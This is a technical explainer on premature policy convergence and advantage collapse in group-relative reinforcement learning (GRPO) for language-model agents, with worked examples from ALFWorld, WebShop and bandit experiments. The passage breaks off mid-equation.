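# Premature policy convergence in group-relative reinforcement learning for language-model agents

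## How a language-model agent learns from groups of its own attempts

Premature policy convergence is a failure of reinforcement learning in which a learner settles on a few actions before it has found better ones. In reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives a score, and an algorithm makes the actions behind high scores more likely. Researchers now apply it to language models that work as agents, carrying out a task over many steps by sending commands to a game, a website or a search engine and receiving text in return. One common method, group-relative reinforcement learning, runs several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

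The attempts come from the model being trained, so an action that the model has stopped trying can no longer earn a reward. An agent that has mastered a task also does much the same thing every time, so repetition alone doesn't prove that the model has converged too early. Most published experiments on premature convergence use open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in text games, simulated shops, search and mathematics, and larger models may behave differently.

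### An episode in a text kitchen

A simple example is *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), a text game in which an agent does household chores. The agent has to find an object, often clean, heat or cool it, and put it in a stated place. It issues short commands, and the game returns a sentence or two of description.

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) includes one complete attempt by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, after reinforcement learning. The task is "heat some egg and put it in countertop". The opening text lists the furniture of a kitchen, including nine cabinets, thirteen drawers, a fridge, a microwave and two countertops, but doesn't say where the eggs are. The model writes a few lines of reasoning (eggs are usually in a fridge) and then a command to go to the fridge. It finds the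 fridge closed and opens it, but there are no eggs inside, just a bowl, a pan, a plate and a potato. The first countertop has no eggs either, but the second has three. The model then takes an egg, goes to the microwave, opens it, heats the egg, returns to the first countertop and puts the egg down. The attempt takes ten commands, and the model receives the reward for success only after the last. During training, a success earned 10 points and a failure 0, each invalid command subtracted 0.1, and an attempt could last at most 50 steps.

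The *state* of such a game is the full condition of its world at one moment, including the contents of closed drawers. An *observation* is the text the agent receives about that state. Shridhar and colleagues explain that in ALFWorld this text covers only the agent's current location and the effect of its last action, so the game is *partially observable*. Memory of earlier steps can supply some of the missing information, but often not much. Feng and colleagues, for example, gave their agent the last two observations and actions, the current observation and a list of permitted commands. Two different states of the kitchen can therefore look identical to the agent.

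A survey by Zhang, Geng and colleagues, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), treats agent tasks as partially observable Markov decision processes. At step $t$ the world is in state $s_t$, the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and outputs an action $a_t$, and the world moves to a new state drawn from a probability distribution $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. The survey distinguishes free text, which does not change the world, from marked commands that query a tool or change something. In the setup of *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the two are linked because the model first samples its reasoning and then an action that depends on that reasoning.

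The *policy*, written $\pi_\theta$, is the model treated as a rule that gives each possible action a probability, given the agent's observations so far. $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, which training changes. A *rollout*, or trajectory, is one complete attempt from the first observation to the final reward.

### Scoring attempts against one another

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical problem-solving. For each task, the current policy produces a *group* of $G$ rollouts from the same starting point. The policy samples its words at random, so the attempts usually differ. Each rollout $i$ earns a reward $R_i$, and GRPO converts the reward into an *advantage*:

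$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Here mean is the group's average reward and std is the standard deviation of those rewards, a measure of how far they spread around the average. The algorithm makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose two of eight attempts at the egg task succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for each success and 0.0625 for each failure. They average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. Each success therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero apart from rounding. Rewards of 10 and 0 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the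 standard deviation removes the scale. If all eight rewards were equal, every advantage would be zero and the agent would learn nothing from the group.

GRPO then adjusts the parameters to increase the following objective, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, carry over from single answers to whole rollouts (they write it without the final term):

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|\tau_i|}\sum_{k=1}^{|\tau_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,k}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,k},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)\right]$$

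$$\rho_{i,k}=\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_{i,k}\mid\tau_{i,<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(\tau_{i,k}\mid\tau_{i,<k})}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over tasks and over the groups sampled for them. Rollout $\tau_i$ consists of $|\tau_i|$ tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Its $k$-th token is $\tau_{i,k}$, and everything before that token is $\tau_{i,<k}$. The policy that produced the rollouts is $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. The ratio $\rho_{i,k}$ is the token's probability under the policy being updated divided by its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, so it starts at 1 and rises as the token becomes more likely.

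The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer limit. With the common value $\varepsilon = 0.2$, if a token started at a probability of 0.50, the objective stops improving once that probability rises above 0.60 in a successful rollout or falls below 0.40 in a failed one. The min keeps the unclipped value whenever the probability has moved in the wrong direction, so the algorithm can still correct the mistake. Clipping matters only when the algorithm makes several updates from the same batch of rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* reports a single update after each round of sampling, which leaves the ratio at 1, whereas *DAPO* (2025) reports sixteen.

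The last term is an optional penalty for diverging from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it at each token as $x - \log x - 1$, where $x$ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current one. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$, which weights the penalty, is 0.04 in that paper and 0.01 in the ALFWorld runs of Feng and colleagues.

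The advantage $A_i$ has no token index, so every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If the egg rollout had been one of the two successes, the command that heated the egg would get +1.73, and so would the command that opened the fridge, which didn't help. A false statement in the eighth step would also get +1.73, although the model's reasoning there places the egg on the second countertop when the agent had picked it up three steps earlier. A failed attempt that found and heated the egg but never put it down would receive −0.58 on every token, including those in commands that a successful attempt needs. Some of these errors cancel over many groups, because useful commands occur more often in successes, but they don't cancel within a single group.

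### The critic that GRPO leaves out

GRPO took its clipped ratio from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Unlike GRPO, PPO computes advantages with a *critic*, usually a second network, trained alongside the policy. The critic estimates the value of a state, which is the reward the agent can expect from there on. In the simplest version, the advantage of an action is the reward that followed minus the critic's estimate. A good critic would assign a higher value to a kitchen where the agent holds a hot egg than to one where it has wandered off, so the advantages would differ from step to step.

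For language models, the critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it greatly increases the memory and computation needed for training. *DeepSeekMath* also points out that when the reward arrives only at the last token, it is hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. The group average replaces the critic with almost no extra computation, but it is informative only if the group contains enough attempts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO users therefore often draw far more samples per task than PPO users. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question and *DAPO* used 16. Agent rollouts are long and require a lot of computation, and groups of eight are common, as in the work of Feng and colleagues and in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026).

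Neither GRPO nor PPO performs better in every setting. On ALFWorld, Feng and colleagues measured success rates of 72.8% for GRPO and 54.4% for PPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With the 7-billion-parameter model, PPO was slightly ahead, at 80.4% against 77.6%, but the gap was smaller than the variation they report for GRPO across three runs. Wang and colleagues found PPO more stable in two of their games and GRPO more stable in a third, where chance events probably make the value of a state hard to estimate.

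Three variants of GRPO recur in the research on narrowing:

- **DAPO** raises the upper clipping limit (from 0.20 to 0.28 in the published runs), drops the reference penalty, weights all tokens equally instead of all answers, and replaces groups in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed.
- **Dr. GRPO**, from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, removes the division by the standard deviation and the division by the rollout's length.
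- **GiGPO**, the method of Feng and colleagues, adds a second comparison among actions that different rollouts took from the same state.

The two divisions that Dr. GRPO removes, by standard deviation and by response length, both affect what the agent learns. Without the division by standard deviation, the advantages in the eight-rollout example are +0.75 for a success and −0.25 for a failure. If only one of the eight rollouts succeeded, its advantage would be +0.88, compared with +2.65 under ordinary GRPO. Ordinary GRPO therefore gives more weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts have the same outcome. Dividing by length reduces the penalty on each token of a long failure, and Liu and colleagues argue that this favours long wrong answers. According to the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026), one sign of this is that responses grow longer while accuracy stays flat.

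### The test environments

Researchers study these methods mostly in a few small simulated environments. ALFWorld has six types of household task in 120 simulated rooms, and Shridhar and colleagues held back some rooms to test whether an agent can cope with a new layout. A failed command returns only "Nothing happens", and they observed that an agent that chooses actions without randomness tends to repeat the command. In WebShop, the agent receives a shopping request with details such as colour, size and maximum price. It then searches a simulated store of more than 1.1 million products, clicks through pages and buys something.

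Sokoban is a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto marked squares of a grid. It cannot pull them, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal while avoiding holes. The ice is slippery, so the agent may move in a direction it did not choose, and luck can make a good plan fail or a bad one succeed.

The multi-armed bandit is the simplest of the five. The agent chooses among several options, or arms, each of which pays out at random from its own distribution. Wang and colleagues use two arms named after professions, such as teacher and engineer, and the names hint at which arm is riskier and pays better. Each episode is a single decision. They trained 0.5-billion-parameter models on the bandit, Sokoban and FrozenLake, and a 3-billion-parameter model on WebShop, with at most five turns per episode. These games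 make it easy to see what an agent is doing, but they are very different from the tasks companies give their strongest models.

### Exploration and exploitation

Bandits are the textbook setting for a dilemma found throughout reinforcement learning. An agent that has tried each arm a few times can choose the one with the best results so far (*exploitation*) or try another in case the early results were misleading (*exploration*). Exploration sacrifices reward now but may bring more later. An agent that exploits too early can stay with the second-best arm indefinitely because it never collects the evidence that would reveal its mistake.

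In each round, GRPO trains the current policy on its own new rollouts, whereas a model in supervised training imitates a fixed collection of examples. A GRPO update that makes a behaviour rarer therefore also makes it rarer in the data for the next update. Fresh rollouts are still worth using because they can improve learning. *DeepSeekMath* compared two otherwise similar methods, one learning from answers sampled by the current model and the other from answers sampled once at the start, and the first became clearly better late in training. Wang and colleagues likewise found that agents learned faster from fresh rollouts than from batches reused for five or ten updates.

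Suppose that only one attempt in a hundred looks in the right cupboard. A group of eight will contain at least one such attempt with probability $1 - 0.99^8$, about 7.7%, or roughly one group in thirteen. If training on other successes lowers the chance to one in a thousand, only about one group in 125 will contain such an attempt. Liu and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which a policy never samples a successful attempt and reinforcement learning therefore has no reward signal for improving it. Negative advantages lower the probability of failed actions and raise that of the alternatives, both tried and untried, but they provide no evidence about which alternatives are good.

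## What makes a narrow policy frozen rather than settled

An agent can stop trying an action because the action is bad, or because the agent tried it too rarely to learn that it is good. Telling the two cases apart requires checking whether the behaviour is narrow, whether the policy is still changing, and whether the model is capable of better behaviour.

### Narrowness, change and reach

A policy is *narrow* if in each situation it puts nearly all its probability on a few actions, good or bad. A researcher might require, for example, that the two most likely actions together have 95% of the probability. Narrowness has to be measured in each situation because totals over many situations can mislead. An agent may issue ten different commands in an episode and still be narrow, if it would issue the same ten every time. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) asked language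 models to choose between two matched products, one of which carried a marketing claim, and listed that product first in exactly half the trials. A model that always takes the first product then picks the promoted one 50% of the time, which looks like indifference.

It can be hard to tell from a training curve whether the policy is still changing. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a run that levelled off early because the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, had decayed. When the researchers restarted from that point at a constant rate, accuracy on the more lenient of their two scores rose from 30.0% to 40.8% over 2,000 steps.

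A behaviour is within *reach* if the same model can produce it under some procedure that one can name, such as drawing many more samples or training with a different reward. Without this condition, every weak model would count as frozen, because a stronger one would do better. A behaviour can be within reach even after a long run of failures. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied a family of programming puzzles that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model failed to solve even with 128 attempts at each. Plain GRPO made no progress. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and after this warm-up went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps, and then its success rate jumped to nearly 100%. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves, under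 simplifying assumptions, that such a long plateau can precede a rapid rise.

Let $J(\pi)$ be the average reward that a policy earns on a stated set of tasks, and $J_{\mathrm{reach}}$ the highest average that the same model could earn by a stated procedure. The policy's shortfall is

$$\Delta = J_{\mathrm{reach}} - J(\pi)$$

A narrow policy is *settled* if its shortfall is close to zero. It is *frozen* if the shortfall is large and doesn't shrink with further training under the same settings, at a learning rate that still changes the parameters. A narrow policy with a large but shrinking shortfall is still learning.

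The amount of further training has to be stated as well, because a language model rarely gives an action a probability of exactly zero. Suppose a bandit has two arms: A pays out on 60% of pulls and B on 90%. If the policy pulls B once in 100,000 tries, then 1,000 groups of eight contain 8,000 pulls, and the chance that B appears even once is $1 - 0.99999^{8000}$, about 7.7%. Over 1,000 groups the policy is frozen for practical purposes, but over ten million it might not be. The same two arms show how the answers to the three questions can vary:

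| Policy | Narrow? | Still changing? | Better behaviour in reach? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.999% on B, constant | yes | no | no | settled |
| 99.999% on A, constant | yes | no | yes | frozen |
| 99% on A, B's share growing | yes | yes | yes | still learning |
| 50% on each, learning rate at zero | no | no | yes | stalled, but not narrow |
| 50% on each, B's share growing | no | yes | yes | early in training |

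If both arms paid out on 60% of pulls, none of these policies would have anything better in reach.

*Beyond variance reduction* (2020) produced both settled and frozen policies with one algorithm. It trained simple policies on a two-armed bandit with fixed rewards of 1 and 0. It used a baseline of −1, so even the zero-reward arm had a positive advantage whenever the policy pulled it. In 100 runs at each of three step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% converged on the zero-reward arm, with more failures at larger steps. These rates don't carry over to GRPO, which uses the group's mean reward as its baseline and so would penalise the zero-reward arm in any group that contained both arms.

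### Hard cases

An agent that always takes the one shortest path through a fixed maze is narrow and settled. *Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that when the environment is fully known, some deterministic policy is optimal. In a toy exercise from the same paper, a model was rewarded only for repeating a given token exactly three times, and the test used different tokens from the training. A model trained with conventional reinforcement learning memorised the training answers and failed the test. A policy can therefore be settled on its training tasks and fall far short on others.

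An agent that always buys the first search result and succeeds 60% of the time is narrow, but its success rate alone doesn't show whether it is settled or frozen. If the listings contain nothing that would help it choose better, it is settled. But suppose comparing two listings would raise success to 80%, and the model is able to compare them. The agent is then frozen if further training leaves it at 60%.

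In the simulated shop WebShop, the first result is usually wrong. *WebShop* (2022), which introduced the shop, tested a fixed rule that searches for the exact words of the request and buys the first item. The rule succeeded about 10% of the time. A program that picked the best item and options from the same searches succeeded 85.4% of the time, but it had access to the hidden scoring and needed hundreds or thousands of steps per purchase. The searches therefore did return good products, but a given model might still have been unable to find them. Capable models also take first offers without any training on the task. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal every time in some conditions.

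Shorter episodes are ambiguous too, because an agent may have found a quicker way to do the job or may just be browsing less. The 2022 shopping agent, built on the small language model BERT, first imitated people and then went through reinforcement learning, after which it mostly stopped browsing. Its average episode fell from 9.4 to 4.8 steps, but success stayed at about 29% and it became worse at choosing options such as size and colour. *Reinforcement Learning Optimization for Large-Scale Learning* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the same shop, and that agent did find a quicker way, with the number of actions falling from over seven to around four while success rose from 37% to over 85%.

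An agent may also reword its reasoning at every attempt and never change its action. Its behaviour is still narrow, because only the action affects the environment. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found something close to this in deterministic games, where models that returned to an earlier position repeated the same poor sequence of moves despite their apparent reasoning. Reasoning and behaviour can also lose variety separately, and *RAGEN-2* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that turns into a template from behaviour that concentrates on a few easily repeated patterns. If the unchanging action is the best one, the agent is settled, however much its reasoning varies.

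An agent that acts at random isn't narrow, so it is neither frozen nor settled, but it can still stop learning. *CIGPO* (2026) describes a GRPO run on multi-step question answering in which every attempt broke the required format and earned the same penalty of −2. All advantages were therefore zero and learning stopped, while the model produced garbled and highly random text. Such a run needs repair as much as a frozen one, but more randomness would not help.

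Advantages also fall to zero when every attempt succeeds. If the reward measures only success, no policy can score higher, so a narrow one is settled. If the reward also measures speed, though, an agent that takes ten commands where six would do may still have a shortfall.

### Why logs of behaviour are not enough

Whether a policy is frozen or settled depends on the rewards of actions the agent did not take. Suppose an agent has pulled arm A 8,000 times and arm B never. If its policy was constant over that period, we can be 95% confident that it pulls B less than about 0.04% of the time (roughly 3 divided by 8,000). But the log doesn't show how often B gives a reward. The log would be the same if B gave a reward on 90% of pulls, more often than A, which would make the policy frozen, or on 30%, less often than A, which would make it settled.

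Logs can rule out freezing when the agent already earns the highest possible reward. Older logs can also contain successful attempts at B, which are evidence that the agent could do better. Even then, finding out whether B would come back requires continuing the training. Without such a record, finding out whether B is better requires making the agent try it.

### Exploration across training and within an episode

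Exploration can happen either across training, through differences between rollouts of one task, or within a single episode, as the agent adjusts its actions to the results it observes. Zhang and colleagues point out in *Beyond Markovian* that conventional reinforcement learning confines exploration to training and rewards pure exploitation afterwards. In their example, four answers are equally likely to be correct. A policy that cannot react to feedback finds the right one a quarter of the time, while a policy that tries a new answer after each failure always finds it.

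A policy can be completely narrow and still explore within an episode. The bandit algorithm UCB (Upper Confidence Bound) is an example. At step $t$ it chooses the arm with the highest value of

$$Q_t(a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(a)}}$$

where $Q_t(a)$ is the average reward from arm $a$ so far, $N_t(a)$ is the number of times the algorithm has pulled it, and $C$ is a constant. The second term is large for arms with few pulls, so UCB tries every arm and returns to neglected ones. Yet it involves no randomness, and the same history always leads to the same choice. An agent that searches a kitchen cabinet by cabinet in a fixed order is similar.

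Random sampling can make an agent's behaviour look more varied without making it explore well. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) concludes that raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, mainly changed how behaviour looked and left a rigid strategy in place. Training can target exploration more directly. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trained agents over several linked episodes, so that an agent could use what it learned in an early attempt to do better in a later one. In the puzzle game Minesweeper, these agents kept more variety in their behaviour than agents trained with standard reinforcement learning, and they succeeded more often.

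### Bandits as a clean test

The hardest thing to establish is usually whether better behaviour is within the model's reach. This is easy in a bandit problem, because the experimenter knows which arm is best and a model that can name one arm can name any other. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) used bandits to test GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 without further training. The main version had five arms. The best paid out on 60% of pulls and the others on 40%.

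The most common failure was a *suffix failure*, in which the agent never chooses the best arm again after some point in the episode. With a basic prompt and 500 pulls, GPT-4 failed this way in more than 60% of 20 runs. The temperature was zero, so its choices involved no random sampling. In other setups, the agent failed in the opposite way, spreading its pulls almost evenly over the arms and never converging on the best one.

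Newer models still commit early. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gave models a limited number of queries to find the best solution in search problems where some options look good early but lead to worse solutions. GPT-5 earned 62% as much reward as a baseline of a few lines of code in a tree search with 36 queries, and 93% as much in a logic puzzle with 48. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents delegated work to one of two partners for 50 rounds. They typically committed to one within the first few rounds, sometimes the worse one. None of these models' parameters changed during the tests, so they weren't frozen policies in the sense defined above. But a model that commits early in an episode starts any later training with that tendency.

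### Greediness before and after reinforcement learning

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured this habit before and after reinforcement learning. They gave Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters text descriptions of a room with 5, 10 or 20 coloured buttons. Each button paid a random amount around its own hidden average. The model saw its earlier choices and rewards, wrote a short piece of reasoning and pressed a button, for 50 steps in all. Schmied and colleagues tracked *action coverage*, the share of the available actions $\mathcal{A}$ that the agent had tried at least once by step $t$:

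$$C_t = \frac{|\{a \in \mathcal{A} : N_t(a) > 0\}|}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

An agent that has pressed four of ten buttons has 40% coverage, whether it pressed each of the four once or pressed one of them 47 times. In environments with many states, coverage has to count the states reached as well as the actions tried.

Before any training on the task, average coverage after 50 steps was:

| Model | 10 buttons | 20 buttons |
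|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 40% | – |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 65% | – |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 65% | 45% |

With ten buttons, coverage stopped growing after about ten steps because the models kept returning to the best button they had found. Without written reasoning, all three sizes tried only about 25% of the ten buttons. When the task's wording used numbers instead of colours, the largest model's coverage rose to almost 90% with ten options and 60% with twenty. Schmied and colleagues (2026) later found the same biases in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

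Ignorance of a better strategy explains only part of this. When asked to work out the UCB values, the 27-billion-parameter model identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. But after a correct calculation, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and the best button tried so far 58% of the time.

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2-billion-parameter model on the bandits for 30,000 updates. They used PPO's clipped objective but ran one attempt per bandit and scored each action by the rewards that followed it, so this was not group-relative training. Coverage rose by about 12% with 10 buttons and 13% with 20. These are probably percentage points, since the researchers report elsewhere that the trained model covered about 50% with 10 buttons. Coverage was down at the 10,000-update check before it recovered, so anyone who stopped there would have concluded that training reduces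 exploration. The evaluation used a temperature of zero, so the gain reflects a change in how the model explores within an episode. Adding a reward of 1 for each untried button the model pressed raised coverage further, from 50% to 70%.

*When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result with Qwen2.5-7B and PPO. On five-armed bandits with 300 pulls, training raised the share of pulls on the best arm from 63.1% to between 79.8% and 85.7%, depending on the reward design. But in 4.7% to 9.4% of episodes (three to six of 64), the trained agents stopped pulling the best arm for the entire second half. The untrained model never did this, but UCB did in three episodes, so the evidence that training added harm is weak.

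The two studies are compatible, because an agent can try more arms and still give up on the best one after a few unlucky pulls. They show that a model may be narrow before reinforcement learning begins, and that reinforcement learning can make it explore more. We therefore can't attribute a narrow policy at the end of a run to the training unless someone also measured the model at the start.

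## Groups in which every attempt earns the same reward

GRPO learns from a group only if its attempts earn different rewards. If all the rewards equal the same number $c$, their mean is also $c$ and their standard deviation is zero. Each advantage is then

$$A_i = \frac{c - c}{0 + \epsilon} = 0$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that programs add to avoid dividing by zero. Every term of the objective that contains $A_i$ vanishes with it, whatever the agent did. The attempts may have been word-for-word copies, or they may have failed in eight different ways. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, call this *advantage collapse*.

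Other groups in the same batch still contribute to the update, as does the penalty for diverging from the reference model, if the run uses one. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a collapsed group contributes only this penalty, which pulls the policy back towards the model from before training.

### How often to expect it

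Suppose that attempts at a task succeed independently with probability $p$, and that the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. All $G$ attempts succeed with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, so

$$P(\text{equal rewards}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Success probability $p$ | $G=2$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
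| 0.3 or 0.7 | 58% | 6% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 68% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 82% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 91% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 98% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

At a 10% success rate, larger groups nearly solve the problem. At 1%, even groups of 64 attempts have equal rewards more than half the time. The formula applies to one task at a time, and an average success rate over tasks can hide how often rewards are equal. A model that solves half its tasks 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time has an average success rate of 50%, but in 92% of its groups of eight, every attempt earns the same reward.

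In an environment without chance events, a narrow policy makes a group more likely to earn identical rewards, because repeating the same actions always earns the same reward. Where chance affects the reward, a narrow policy can still produce mixed rewards. For example, an agent that always pulls a bandit arm with a 60% chance of a reward gets mixed rewards in 98% of its groups of eight, although all its attempts are identical. Reward variance measures how much outcomes differ, so it can be high even when the agent explores nothing.

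### Stuck or finished

Groups in which every attempt fails need a different response from groups in which every attempt succeeds. When all attempts fail, the agent may be stuck, because the reward doesn't show which failure came closest. Progress then depends on a rare success or on someone changing the reward, as Sun and colleagues did when they gave partial credit on programming puzzles. When all attempts succeed, the agent may have finished learning the task.

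Counts that combine all-failure and all-success groups are hard to interpret. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the log of a GRPO run on mathematics problems with groups of eight attempts. In 58.8% of its 16,882 training steps, the rewards within a group had no variance. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. They interpret this as a failure that the model doesn't outgrow, but the share would also rise if the model were solving more of the problems.

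Hu and colleagues found a similar trend in an agent that operates a phone from screenshots, built on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. Under ordinary GRPO, the share of advantages within 0.01 of zero grew from 14% at the start of reinforcement learning to 48% later. The reward for choosing a screen position can vary smoothly with distance from the right spot, whereas a command such as "back" or "end the task" is mostly right or wrong. They also report that the policy became more deterministic during training, so groups with all-zero or all-one rewards became common. The 48% does not separate all-zero groups from all-one groups, so it could reflect tasks the agent had mastered as well as lost chances to learn.

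He and colleagues break these groups down for one model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. In its GRPO runs, every attempt failed in 24.8% of groups and every attempt succeeded in 15.2%. More than a third of the groups with identical rewards therefore came from problems the model could already solve reliably.

### The Advantage Collapse Rate

To track the problem during training, He and colleagues define the Advantage Collapse Rate (ACR) of a batch of $N$ groups as

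$$\mathrm{ACR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\sigma_j < 10^{-6}\right]$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in group $j$, and the bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. GRPO already computes these standard deviations, so the measure costs almost nothing.

He and colleagues trained six Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 500 mathematics problems of medium difficulty. The average ACR ranged from 28% for the largest model to 45% for the smallest. These figures are shares of groups by the team's own definition, although the team describes them as shares of training batches.

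They also compared 245 configurations, combining five model sizes, seven levels of problem difficulty and seven group sizes. They averaged the ACR over the first 100 training steps and compared it with final accuracy on MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems. The best straight line through the results was

$$\text{final accuracy (\%)} = 51.4 - 29.6 \times \mathrm{ACR}_{100}$$

The line predicts a final accuracy of 45.5% for a run with an early ACR of 0.2 and 33.6% for a run with an early ACR of 0.6. Its $R^2$ is 0.617, so it accounts for about 62% of the variation in final accuracy.

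That doesn't show that collapse caused the poor results, because the configurations differ in model size and problem difficulty. Both affect the success rate $p$, which largely determines the ACR. Model size also affects final accuracy directly, so a small model would probably do worse even if none of its groups collapsed. In one comparison, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters had an ACR above 0.70 and ended below 35% accuracy, while those with 3 to 14 billion had an ACR below 0.40 and ended above 50%.

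Across the GRPO runs of the six models in the main experiment, the ACR accounts for about 66% of the variation in final MATH-500 accuracy, while the models' accuracy before training accounts for about 89%. Six models are far too few for a firm conclusion. But the ACR is useful as a forecast only if it predicts something beyond starting ability, and the correlation across the 245 configurations doesn't show whether it does.

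Two further tests by He and colleagues are more informative because they change the ACR while keeping the model and the problems the same. When the group size rose from 2 to 8, the ACR fell from 0.52 to 0.20 and accuracy improved, although larger groups also give each update more attempts to learn from. As the sampling temperature rose from 0.1 to 1.0, the ACR fell steadily from 0.46 to 0.08, but accuracy peaked at temperatures between 0.3 and 0.5. More randomness made the rewards within groups more varied but eventually made the solutions worse. The ACR is still a good measure of how much sampling a run wastes, but one can infer little from a high value about whether the policy is frozen without knowing how many of the collapsed groups were failures.

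### Inventing rewards for collapsed groups

He and colleagues propose Adaptive Virtual Sample Policy Optimization (AVSPO) as a remedy. When the ACR exceeds a threshold, which starts at 0.5 and adjusts during training, the algorithm adds $K$ invented rewards to each collapsed group before computing the mean and standard deviation. These rewards have no accompanying text and only shift the average against which the algorithm compares the real attempts. The number $K$ is $G\sqrt{\mathrm{ACR}}$ rounded up, so with groups of eight and an ACR of 0.55, each collapsed group receives six invented rewards.

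If all eight attempts succeeded, the six invented rewards are 6/7, 5/7 and so on down to 1/7. The mean of the 14 rewards is 0.786 and their standard deviation is 0.295, so every real attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.786)/0.295 = +0.73. If all eight failed, the invented rewards run from 0.1 down to 0.017. The mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.034, so every real attempt gets −0.73. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so the two advantages are equal in size even though the invented rewards are much smaller in failed groups.

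These advantages have opposite effects on narrowness. In an all-success group, AVSPO makes every sampled solution more likely. Common solutions are sampled more often, so they get this boost more often, while a correct solution missing from the group becomes less likely. The policy therefore tends to become narrower on tasks it can already do. The bandit experiments in *Beyond variance reduction* show the risk of giving everything the agent samples a positive advantage, though here every sampled attempt has succeeded, so the risk is losing alternative solutions. He et al. prove that the size of these advantages never exceeds 1, and clipping limits each update further. They report no measure of how varied the solutions remained.

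In an all-failure group, AVSPO makes every sampled attempt less likely and so spreads probability over other behaviour, good and bad. He and colleagues prove that the average effect is to lower the total probability of failing. The strength of that effect depends on $p$, however. Writing $A$ for the shared negative advantage, the average update from such a group is

$$A\,\nabla_\theta \log(1-p) = |A|\,\frac{p}{1-p}\,\nabla_\theta \log p$$

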